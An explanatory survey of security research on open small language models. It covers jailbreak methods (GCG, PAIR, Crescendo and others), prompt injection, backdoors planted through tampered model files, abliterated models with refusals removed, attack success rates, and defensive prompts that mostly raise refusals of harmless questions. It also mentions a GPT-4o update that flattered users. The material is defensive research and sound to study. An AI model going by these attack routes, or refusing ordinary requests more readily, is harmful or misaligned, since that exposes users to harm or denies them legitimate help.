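# Security of open small language models and the sharing of their defenses

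## What is an open small language model, and who can attack it?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior comes from its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the continuations are useful. A small language model has few enough weights to run on a phone or a laptop. A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download them.

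The best-known models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centers, and people reach them over the internet. The companies that run them can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. No company has that control over an open small model running on somebody's laptop. What the model will and won't do depends on what its developer trained into it, what others did to the file before it reached the laptop, and what the person running it adds. The security of these models has therefore become a subject of its own, which includes whether a defense that one person writes (an instruction, a filter or a check on files) can protect the many others who run the same model or a similar one.

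### How small, and why

Researchers set different upper limits on the size of a small language model. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers models of 100 million to 5 billion parameters, which run on devices from smartwatches to phones and tablets. It stops at 5 billion because, in September 2024, models of 7 billion still ran mostly in the cloud. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of putting small models into a mobile word game, sets the limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the range from Lu and colleagues for its security tests of 59 models.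 Some other security studies include models of up to 7 or 9 billion.

Memory determines whether a model fits on a device. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.5 at 4 bits, which a phone can hold. Storing weights at lower precision is called quantization, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (PrismML, July 2026) presents an extreme case, a model with 27 billion parameters that the company cut from 54 gigabytes at 16 bits to 3.9, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. Lu and colleagues had expected the meaning of "small" to change as devices gained memory, and within two years it has changed, in this case because the weights shrank.

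One reason to choose a small model is that it takes fewer resources to run. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for a model of 70 to 175 billion. Adapting the smaller model to a special task takes a few hours on a graphics processor. Privacy and offline use are other reasons. If the model runs on the user's device, a patient's notes or a pupil's essay never have to leave it, and the model works without a connection. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of very small models on ordinary processors, cites earlier work that lists delay, connectivity and privacy among the drawbacks of running a model remotely.

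These advantages also create security problems. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider can trace requests to a cloud model, while malicious use of an offline model is far harder to track. They add that a phone has little room for the heavy filters that cloud providers use. Small models are also less dependable. According to *Less Is More*, a small model asked for a simple structured answer may stop halfway, or get the format right and the contents wrong. Such a model may be just as unreliable at following safety rules.

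### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded. An open-weights release only has to include the parameters. In the Initiative's comparison of open weights and open-source AI, the developer of an open-weights model keeps the training code and dataset.

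Security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the definition is still too weak. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, he objects that it lets developers keep training data secret, even though the training data is a neural network's source code.

The research institute Ai2 released five fully open small models on November 30, 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, it also published the training data, the code and 1,707 snapshots taken during training. These are base models for research, without the further training that makes a chatbot, so they are not ready for public use.

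The gap between open weights and open source hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers need only the weights to misuse a model. To check whether anything bad went into a model during training, defenders also need the training data and code. Most open models come without these, so defenders can only probe the trained model.

### From the developer to a laptop

Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta released in September 2024, is an example of an open small language model. Meta controlled the early steps. It first trained the model on a huge body of text, which produced a base model that was good at continuing a document but poor at holding a conversation. It then trained the base model further on conversations, a process called fine-tuning, and taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can teach refusals in several ways, including one described by Wang and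 colleagues, which is to fine-tune on pairs of a malicious prompt and a safe answer. All of these methods adjust the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. The refusals are not stored separately in the model file, and nothing prevents them from being changed.

Meta then uploaded the weights to a hub, a public site where people share models. The main one is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that it has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, and that over 200,000 companies use it. The model count includes models of every size and kind, and many are variants of other models on the site.

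Meta has little control over what happens to a model after uploading it. A volunteer called bartowski quantized the 3-billion-parameter Llama to several levels of precision and put the results on the hub under a separate account. They are in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the model's metadata into a single file, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*. Volunteers do much of this work. Hugging Face counted 45,000 public GGUF models in an undated guide to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

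The user downloads the model with one command that names the uploader's account and the repository, the folder on the hub that holds the files. Ollama downloads a particular 4-bit version if the repository has it, unless the user asks for another. LM Studio, a desktop program, lists the versions in a menu and highlights the one that suits the machine, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*. The user chooses whom to trust at this step by picking an account name.

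The model still can't hold a conversation without a chat template, a small program that comes with it. A model reads one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The template takes a list of messages, each with a role, and joins them into that sequence, with special markers to show who is speaking. Two models built on the same base can need different markers, and using the wrong ones makes such models perform drastically worse, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. Meta wrote the template for Llama, but the volunteer's file contains its own copy, and the owner of a repository can substitute another by adding one small file. The owner can supply a system prompt in the same way.

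The system prompt is the set of instructions that comes before the user's text. The deployer, whoever sets the model up for themselves or others, normally writes it. In Google's instructions for its Gemma 4 models, the system prompt is an option in the command that starts the model, so whoever types the command can write, change or omit it. The user then types a question, the template wraps it, and the model answers.

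### Three attackers and a homework assistant

Suppose a school runs this Llama model as a homework assistant. A technician downloads a quantized copy, puts it on the school's server and writes a system prompt telling the model to help with homework and explain things without writing pupils' essays for them. The technician also includes an instruction to refuse anything dangerous, which is a defensive prompt.

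A pupil at the keyboard can send text and read the answers, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls query access in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025). This is enough to attempt two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. A prompt injection is text that overrides the deployer's instructions, for instance by getting the assistant to write the whole essay. The school's instructions forbid this, but Meta never trained the model to refuse it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, which includes most jailbreaks.

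Injected text can come from someone other than the user. A pupil might unknowingly paste in a web page where someone has hidden instructions, and the model will read them in the same sequence as the school's instructions. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The template's markers show who supplied each piece of text, but the model follows them only because it has learned to, and it does so imperfectly. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the current remedies as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

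Open weights give the pupil some extra help. Wang and colleagues sort jailbreakers by what they can see: only the model's answers (black-box), the answers and the probabilities of each next token (gray-box), or all of the model's internals (white-box). Five of the twelve attack methods they tested need white-box access, which users of a closed model don't normally get. Anyone who knows which open model the school runs can download the same one, search at home for a prompt that works, and type it in at school. The prompt may fail there because the school's system prompt changes the model's input, but the search doesn't use the school's server and leaves no trace on it.

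The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful requests that the model fulfills ÷ harmful requests that the attacker tries

Wang and colleagues used 70 harmful questions, spread evenly over 14 categories of risk, and had a second language model label each answer safe or unsafe. If 28 of the 70 answers are unsafe, the ASR is 40 percent. Most of their small models had an average ASR above that under attack. The ASR depends on the questions, the attack and the judge, so rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly. Judging is particularly difficult with small models because their answers can be so repetitive or garbled that an automatic judge misses harm a person would notice. A rate per attempt also understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. At an ASR of 5 percent, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has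 a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose the pupil downloads the model at home. The school's system prompt and any filter the technician installed stay on the school's server, so the pupil doesn't have to get past either one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls outside filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The safety training remains, but a person who has the weights can alter that too. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make the work onerous. For this attacker, ASR is therefore less informative than tamper resistance, which is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights.

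Many people won't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because someone else already has. Hugging Face's Ollama guide suggests four models to try, and one is an "abliterated" Llama of 8 billion parameters, a copy whose maker has removed the refusals. It runs with the same one-line command as the others. Developers also can't recall copies of an open model once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

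The school can do nothing about the laptop at home. The pupil is not attacking the school's assistant there, so a better system prompt would make no difference. The people at risk are those the pupil means to harm, and only Meta had a chance to make the weights harder to alter, before it released them.

The remaining attacker supplies a tampered model file. Suppose the technician had downloaded the same Llama from another account, one with a plausible name, whose owner had altered it. Open models often pass through many hands, and Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that some trigger sets off. A backdoor in the weights could make the model ignore the school's instructions when the trigger appears. The owner could also alter the chat template, in which case the instructions may not reach the model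 intact.

In this case the pupils are among the victims, and their questions are honest, so a defensive prompt against jailbreaks doesn't help. Testing the assistant with jailbreak prompts may not reveal the problem either, since the model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Checking the file before anyone loads it could help. However, a mismatch with Meta's original wouldn't show tampering, because the volunteer's honest quantization rewrites the weights throughout the file, and even a clean copy doesn't match.

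## How often do small open models comply with harmful requests?

Until the school adds its own defenses, its homework assistant has only the refusals that Meta trained into the model. After such training, some small models refuse nearly every plainly worded request for help with a crime, while others answer most of them. A model that refuses a plainly worded request will often answer the same request when it is disguised.

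### The largest test

Wang and colleagues have run the largest test so far, on 59 chat models from 15 families. The models were released between April 2023 and April 2025, and the smallest has 135 million parameters. Each ran with its default template and any safety training its developer had given it. The 70 questions include some about fraud, malware and harm to children, but also some about political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice.

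The study counts twelve attack methods, though one of them is just the plain question. The other eleven disguise or embellish it:

- GCG and four similar methods search for a string of odd-looking text that, at the end of the question, makes the model more likely to start its answer with agreement.
- AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive start from a jailbreak template and refine the prompt automatically.
- HumanJailbreaks pastes the question into templates that circulate online.
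- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the question repeatedly in light of the target's answers.
- PAP rewrites the question with techniques of persuasion.
- Crescendo works up to the question over a conversation that starts innocently.

A classifier from HarmBench, an earlier benchmark, labeled the answers. It agrees with human judges about 93 percent of the time.

Thirty-six of the 59 models (61.0 percent) had an average ASR above 40 percent across the twelve methods, and 22 (37.3 percent) complied with more than half of the plain questions. The table gives ASRs in percent for seven of the small models and, in the last two rows, for the larger models that Wang and colleagues included for comparison. The average covers all twelve methods.

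| Model | Plain question | PAIR | SimpleAdaptive | GCG | Crescendo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 73 | 89 | 60 | 49 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 | 63 | 80 | 54 | 47 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11 | 54 | 83 | 46 | 43 | 38 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 37 | 33 | 59 | 54 | 28 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 76 | 84 | 80 | 69 | 46 | 68 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat-v1.0 | 71 | 77 | 30 | 59 | 41 | 59 |
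| MobiLlama-1B | 64 | 21 | 44 | 57 | 9 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 73 | 96 | 67 | 46 | 41 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 19 | 76 | 94 | 59 | 40 | 51 |

The share of models that answer plain harmful requests depends heavily on which models one counts. Six of the 22 are successive versions of one 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama. Of the study's 23 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, only Alibaba's Qwen1.5-1.8B is among the 22. A recent model from a large developer will probably refuse most plain harmful requests.

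The average ASR makes these models look safer than they are. The school's Llama-3.2-3B scores 39 percent, just under the 40 percent line, but that is an average over twelve methods, and an attacker can choose a more effective one. With SimpleAdaptive, the ASR is 89 percent. An attacker also has time to try several methods, since preparing one prompt on the researchers' server took about 5 minutes with PAIR, 9 with SimpleAdaptive and 20 with GCG.

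The larger models also average more than 40 percent, so the 61.0 percent figure doesn't show that small models resist elaborate attacks any worse than large ones. The evidence on plain questions is mixed. StableLM's 12-billion-parameter model answered 19 percent of them, while two 1.6-billion-parameter models from the same series answered 61 and 76 percent. In the Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 23 percent and the 14-billion-parameter model answered 20 percent.

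The ASR also varied with the kind of request. Averaged over models and methods, it was about 60 percent for questions about illegal activity and 18 percent for health advice. Each category has only five questions, so most of the ranking is uncertain. For physical harm, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 56 percent. Figures for single models are also rough. Llama-3.2-3B's 27 percent represents 19 of 70 questions, with a margin of about 10 points either way.

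### When failing to understand looks like refusing

MobiLlama-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both comply with harmful requests 39 percent of the time on average, but they are vulnerable to different prompts. Llama refuses most harmful questions when they are asked plainly but complies with more elaborate prompts. MobiLlama answers 64 percent of the plain questions, yet Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeds against it only 9 percent of the time.

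Wang and colleagues suspected that MobiLlama and similar models were losing track of what the prompts asked, so they had another model score how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed to resist elaborate attacks best had the lowest scores, and their answers lost the most relevance when the prompt became complicated. They also translated the questions into six languages. Models that officially support only English rarely gave harmful answers to questions in Swahili, probably because they could hardly write the language.

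Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) had noticed the same thing in an earlier test of 13 small models, reported in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*. TinyLlama complied with 64 percent of plain harmful requests but only 9 percent of those with a key word drawn in typed characters. When the researchers read the answers, they found meaningless phrases instead of the refusals they had expected. The judge had correctly marked these phrases as harmless.

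A low attack success rate (ASR) under an elaborate attack is a sign of safety only if the model also refuses the same request stated plainly. If the attack fails only because the model doesn't understand the prompt, that gives no protection against someone who asks directly. Even the protection against elaborate attacks disappears when the developer releases a more capable successor.

Successful attacks can also produce answers with little useful content. Wang and colleagues measured how often the harmful answers repeated three-word sequences. The repetition rate was 0.8 for Dolly, an early model from Databricks, and above 0.4 for most of the weaker families, compared with under 0.05 for the two larger models. In one example, TinyLlama answered a request for ways to hurt people by repeating a single generic phrase. Such text scores highly on some automatic measures of fluency because it is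 so predictable.

The researchers conclude that small models can do only limited practical harm because they can't write coherent, detailed instructions. That is reasonable for Dolly and TinyLlama, but less so for Llama 3.2, which they found could write fluent harmful answers without repeating itself. Some harms also take very little skill to cause, since even a short, clumsy answer can hurt a pupil who asks about self-harm.

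### Why another study found far fewer harmful answers

Yi and colleagues put plain requests from five public question sets to their models and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. Eight of their ten models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen families complied with fewer than 8 percent of the requests, and the other two complied with about 14 percent. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates, often for the same models.

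A more recent study, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), helps to explain the gap. It put 562 plain harmful requests to three small models as a baseline for other experiments. The next table compares the percentage of plain requests judged successful in each study.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | Kaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
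| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.0 | 1.4 | – |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 15.7 | 14.1 | – |
| MobiLlama-1B | 64.3 | 21.0 | – |
| MobileLLaMA-1.4B | 77.1 | 30.8 | – |

Yi and colleagues and Kaya used different judges but got similar results, which suggests that the questions account for much of the difference. Both used mostly flagrant requests. Some of the 70 questions instead ask for lobbying material or for legal or financial advice, which a developer may never have taught the model to refuse. Offering a legal opinion breaks some providers' policies, but few people would call it dangerous.

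The measured compliance rate also depends on which model judges the responses. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They found that it fulfilled 15 percent of the requests with one judge model, and 36 percent with another judge and a slightly different setup.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Wang and colleagues repeated the plain-question test on five other question sets, two of which Yi and colleagues had also used, and the same model families were strong and weak each time. Llama-3.2-3B is therefore a far better choice for the school than MobiLlama-1B, although nobody can give a single figure for how often it will comply.

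In both studies, disguised requests often got past models that refused most plain ones. Qwen2.5-3B complied with under 1 percent of the plain requests from Yi and colleagues, but their five jailbreak methods succeeded half the time on average, and GCG 80 percent of the time.

### Training matters more than size

Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that smaller models are less safe. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between model size and average ASR was 0.11, which could easily be chance.

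The average combines two opposite trends related to model capability. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, and its ASR was −0.71 for plain questions, so more capable models tended to answer fewer of them. But the correlation was +0.55 for SimpleAdaptive and +0.54 for Crescendo. More capable models are better at recognizing harmful requests, but also better at following the long, devious instructions that lead to harmful answers. In Hugging Face's SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN succeeded on 34 percent of questions with the 360-million-parameter model and 61 percent with the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

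The ability to read long prompts can also make a model more vulnerable to attack. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions, one that accepts about 4,000 tokens and another that accepts 128,000. AutoDAN, an attack that uses long prompts, succeeded 17 percent of the time against the 4,000-token version and 33 percent against the 128,000-token version.

Yi and colleagues concluded instead that security tends to decline as models get smaller, but their own tables don't support this within model families. Under jailbreak attacks, the average ASR rose from 34 to 42 to 50 percent as Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and from 7 to 24 percent between the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For plain requests to Qwen, it fell with size, from 8 percent to about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern.

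These correlations come from comparing finished models, not from experiments that change one thing at a time. Models of different sizes also differ in their training data, safety training and age, and developers keep much of this secret. For example, Wang and colleagues note that Phi-3-mini matches or beats Llama-3.2-3B on safety, though it was trained on about a third as much text. They suggest that Microsoft's careful selection of the text may be the reason, but acknowledge that the models differ in other ways. The 59 models are also not independent, since TinyLlama alone counts seven times.

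Comparisons between versions of one model are more informative. Many developers follow fine-tuning on example conversations with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the version with DPO had an ASR 10 to 40 percentage points higher. MiniCPM-2B answered 19 percent of plain questions before DPO and 46 percent after. These models often began with a refusal and then complied. The likely explanation is that the preferred answers in the data were mostly the helpful ones, so the training rewarded helpfulness and weakened the refusals.

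Across all twelve methods, the increase averaged 19 points for MiniCPM but only 7 and 9 points for two H2O-Danube models. The important factor seems to be whether the preference data include harmful requests with a refusal as the better answer. DPO itself is probably not the cause, since the developers of Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini also used it and both models do comparatively well.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, gives the clearest evidence that safety examples matter. DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models by training existing small models on the written reasoning of its large model R1. Yi and colleagues found that Llama3-8B complied with 6 percent of plain harmful requests, while the DeepSeek model built on it complied with 47 percent. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline in safety in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Almost all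 of these models' reasoning began with how to do what the user had asked, without considering whether to do it.

The makers of two other distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters included reasoning about safety in the training data. These models had the lowest average attack success rates (ASRs) in the study, 0.067 for STAR1-R1-Distill-1.5B and 0.016 for RealSafe-R1-1.5B, compared with 0.289 for DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter model. So a model this small can learn to refuse even under elaborate attack. But a low ASR alone doesn't show that a model refuses only harmful requests, since one that refused everything would score zero.

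### The dispute over quantization

Most people who run a small model at home run a quantized copy, and researchers disagree about how quantization affects refusals. Wang and colleagues found that quantized copies of Qwen2.5 models were slightly safer than the originals. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to decide how to round the weights, gave the best result, lowering the attack success rate by 15.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding removes some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. Yi and colleagues had already found that quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B did not clearly make it less safe and sometimes made it slightly safer.

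Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) present quantization as a danger in *LiteLMGuard*. They tested seven quantized models before adding their prompt filter for phones. Three of the models, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5, answered 86 to 90 percent of 50 plain harmful requests.

The experiment included no unquantized versions, so it can't show that quantization was the cause. Its judge also counted every response that wasn't a refusal as unsafe, including gibberish. Yi and colleagues had rejected that kind of judge because it inflated the attack success rates of small models. The other four models did much better. Quantized Llama-3.2-3B answered 2 percent of the requests, and Yi and colleagues measured 2.5 percent for the unquantized model on a larger set from the same source, so the quantized copy of that model, at least, looks no worse.

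Nakka and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hong and others as evidence that quantization makes models less trustworthy. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), the same study found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on quantizing finished models inconclusive and cites a finding that results vary more among small models than large ones.

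Quantization can sharply reduce how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantized copies of six models with the originals, or with the most precise copy available. In seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or a similar method, GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, even though the quality of their writing held up. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B had the largest drop. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, which contradicts what Wang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues found with the same methods.

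Agnihotri and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled from 57 to 78 percent. But it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 3 to 42 percent, so the judge may have counted some incoherent answers as compliance. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the same kind of quantization raised compliance only from 15 to 19 percent, and AWQ, another quantization method, lowered it to 11 percent.

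Kaya offers the best explanation for these contradictions. A quantized copy is the original model plus a small rounding error in each weight, and in principle any disturbance of that size might weaken refusals. To test this, Kaya compared ordinary 4-bit copies with copies whose errors were equally large but shuffled or random.

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it wasn't better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the experimenter supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24 percent of the time, up from 18 percent for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

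The shuffled and random errors pushed the two affected models in both directions and had almost no effect on average. When Kaya reversed the real errors, the estimated effect reversed, and when she or he doubled them, it grew. The change in behavior therefore depends on the pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. This would explain why careful researchers reached opposite conclusions. The study covers only three models, and only Kaya labeled answers by hand, but no other study here separates the pattern of the errors from their size.

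Q4_K_M, the 4-bit GGUF version that Ollama downloads by default and the usual choice for home use, looks relatively safe. Kaya found that it changed neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B significantly, and it changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in the six models that Kadadekar tested. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after the full set of safety checks. Kaya didn't test GGUF files made with an importance matrix, a refinement that accounts for which weights matter most.

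The school's technician can check the downloaded copy by running the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests through it and Meta's original, then comparing the overall rates rather than individual verdicts. Even 8-bit quantization, which left Llama's overall rate almost unchanged, changed the verdict on one request in ten in Kaya's test with supplied opening words.

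## How does a safety instruction in the prompt protect a model?

The defensive prompt that the school's technician wrote for Llama-3.2-3B costs almost nothing, works in any program that runs the model, and can be emailed to other schools. It does not change the weights Meta released, so any protection has to come from changing the model's input.

### Why added text matters when the weights stay fixed

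A language model writes one token at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product, which for an answer of three tokens is:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is the full prompt, y is the answer, y₁ to y₃ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". The weights determine how the model turns text into probabilities. The system prompt is part of x, so changing it changes the probabilities even though the weights stay the same.

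Suppose a model given only a harmful request has a 0.3 probability of starting its response with something like "I'm sorry" and a 0.7 probability of starting with something like "Sure, here is". Putting the technician's instruction before the request might change these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 (all of these numbers are invented). Every later token depends on the opening, so a response that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

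But a probability of 0.1 isn't zero, and nothing in the system checks the answer against the instruction. Unlike a password check, which either admits a user or doesn't, a defensive prompt is more text that only shifts probabilities, and the attacker's text in the same sequence shifts them the other way.

### Better judgment or more refusals?

A safety prompt might help a model recognize harmful requests, or the model might already recognize them and the prompt might just make it refuse more often. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on eight open chat models with 7 billion parameters in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as capturing a person and capturing moments with a camera. They recorded the activations in each model's last layer at the end of each question,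 with and without a safety prompt.

The harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, toward the region where the model tends to refuse, but didn't noticeably separate them further.

Adding Llama-2's official safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions that OpenChat-3.5 complied with from 67 to 12 percent. Llama-2 itself complied with none of them even without the prompt, but adding it raised the share of harmless questions that Llama-2 refused from 4 to 21 percent.

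Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.9) = 1.28, with the same values made negative for 0.2 and 0.1. Then:

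d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals distinguish better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Suppose the homework assistant refuses 80 percent of harmful questions and 10 percent of harmless ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and its c is 0.22. A stricter instruction raises these rates to 90 and 20 percent. Its d′ is still 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, but its c falls to −0.22. The assistant is no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, though it looks safer on a test with only harmful questions. If 10 of every 1,000 questions are harmful, the stricter instruction makes the assistant refuse one more harmful question and 99 more harmless ones.

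Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern in 13 models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification, and made each one vague, explicit, or explicit with a rule for doubtful cases. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that stressed refusal than under those that stressed answering. Making the prompts clearer lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ at about 2.4. The choice of priority affected d′ slightly, and d′ was highest under the prompts that stressed answering. It varied far more between models, so a school that wants better judgment should look for a better model before rewriting the prompt.

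These measurements depend on an 8-billion-parameter model that labeled the answers, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 answers. But the conclusion matches what Zheng and colleagues saw inside much older models. It is also consistent with experiments that directly alter a model's internal numbers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a "refusal direction" to those numbers generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, though the effect varied a lot between model families. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, cites two recent papers as evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separable processes.

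According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches models to associate refusal with everything in the harmful examples, including innocent parts such as the wording of a plea for help, so they more often refuse harmless questions that resemble those parts. A safety prompt that pushes every question toward refusal will presumably make models refuse these harmless questions first.

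### Reminders, rankings and text found by search

Self-Reminder, published in 2023, is one of the simplest defensive prompts. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a one-sentence version that tells the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. The version they used on Mistral addresses the model as ChatGPT, a different company's product.

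Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, think a reminder should also establish which goal takes priority when helpfulness and safety conflict. Developers train models for both goals but seldom teach them this priority, and jailbreaks exploit the gap. In their prompt, Goal Prioritization, the researchers tell the model to put safety before helpfulness and give two worked examples: a question about getting good grades that receives a full answer, and a disguised request for attack instructions that receives a refusal. In both examples, the model first writes a line of "internal thoughts" about whether the request is safe. Across 1,000 combinations of jailbreaks and harmful questions, this prompt cut ChatGPT's ASR from 66.4 to 3.6 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for Self-Reminder.

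People wrote both of those prompts. Zhou and colleagues instead let a program look for the text, in a method called Robust Prompt Optimization. The program measures two losses, which are both low when the answer in question is likely:

L_adv = −log p(harmful answer | prompt)

L_safe = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The program tries several jailbreaks on a request that already has the current defensive text attached, and picks the most dangerous one, which has the lowest L_adv. It then looks for replacement tokens in the defensive text that lower L_safe against that jailbreak. After every 50 rounds of replacement, it picks the most dangerous jailbreak again so that the defense doesn't specialize in a single attack. The result is a 20-token suffix added after the user's message.

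The search chooses the suffix using only probabilities, so the suffix doesn't have to make sense. Perplexity is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. Xiong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,781 for the suffix and 41 for Goal Prioritization. Zhou and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their answers, mainly when the user's request was short.

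### Defensive Prompt Patch, step by step

Xiong and colleagues wanted a searched prompt that people could read and that didn't spoil ordinary answers. Their program therefore gives every candidate, or patch, two scores:

S_D = log P(s | u ⊕ d)

S_H = log P(h | b ⊕ d)

- d is the candidate patch.
- u is a harmful request, and s is the refusal that it should get.
- b is a harmless question, and h is a good answer to it.
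- ⊕ means joining two pieces of text end to end.
- P is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, multiplied token by token as above.

S_D is the refusal score and S_H the helpfulness score. Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. The total is a weighted sum:

S_T = α S_D + β S_H

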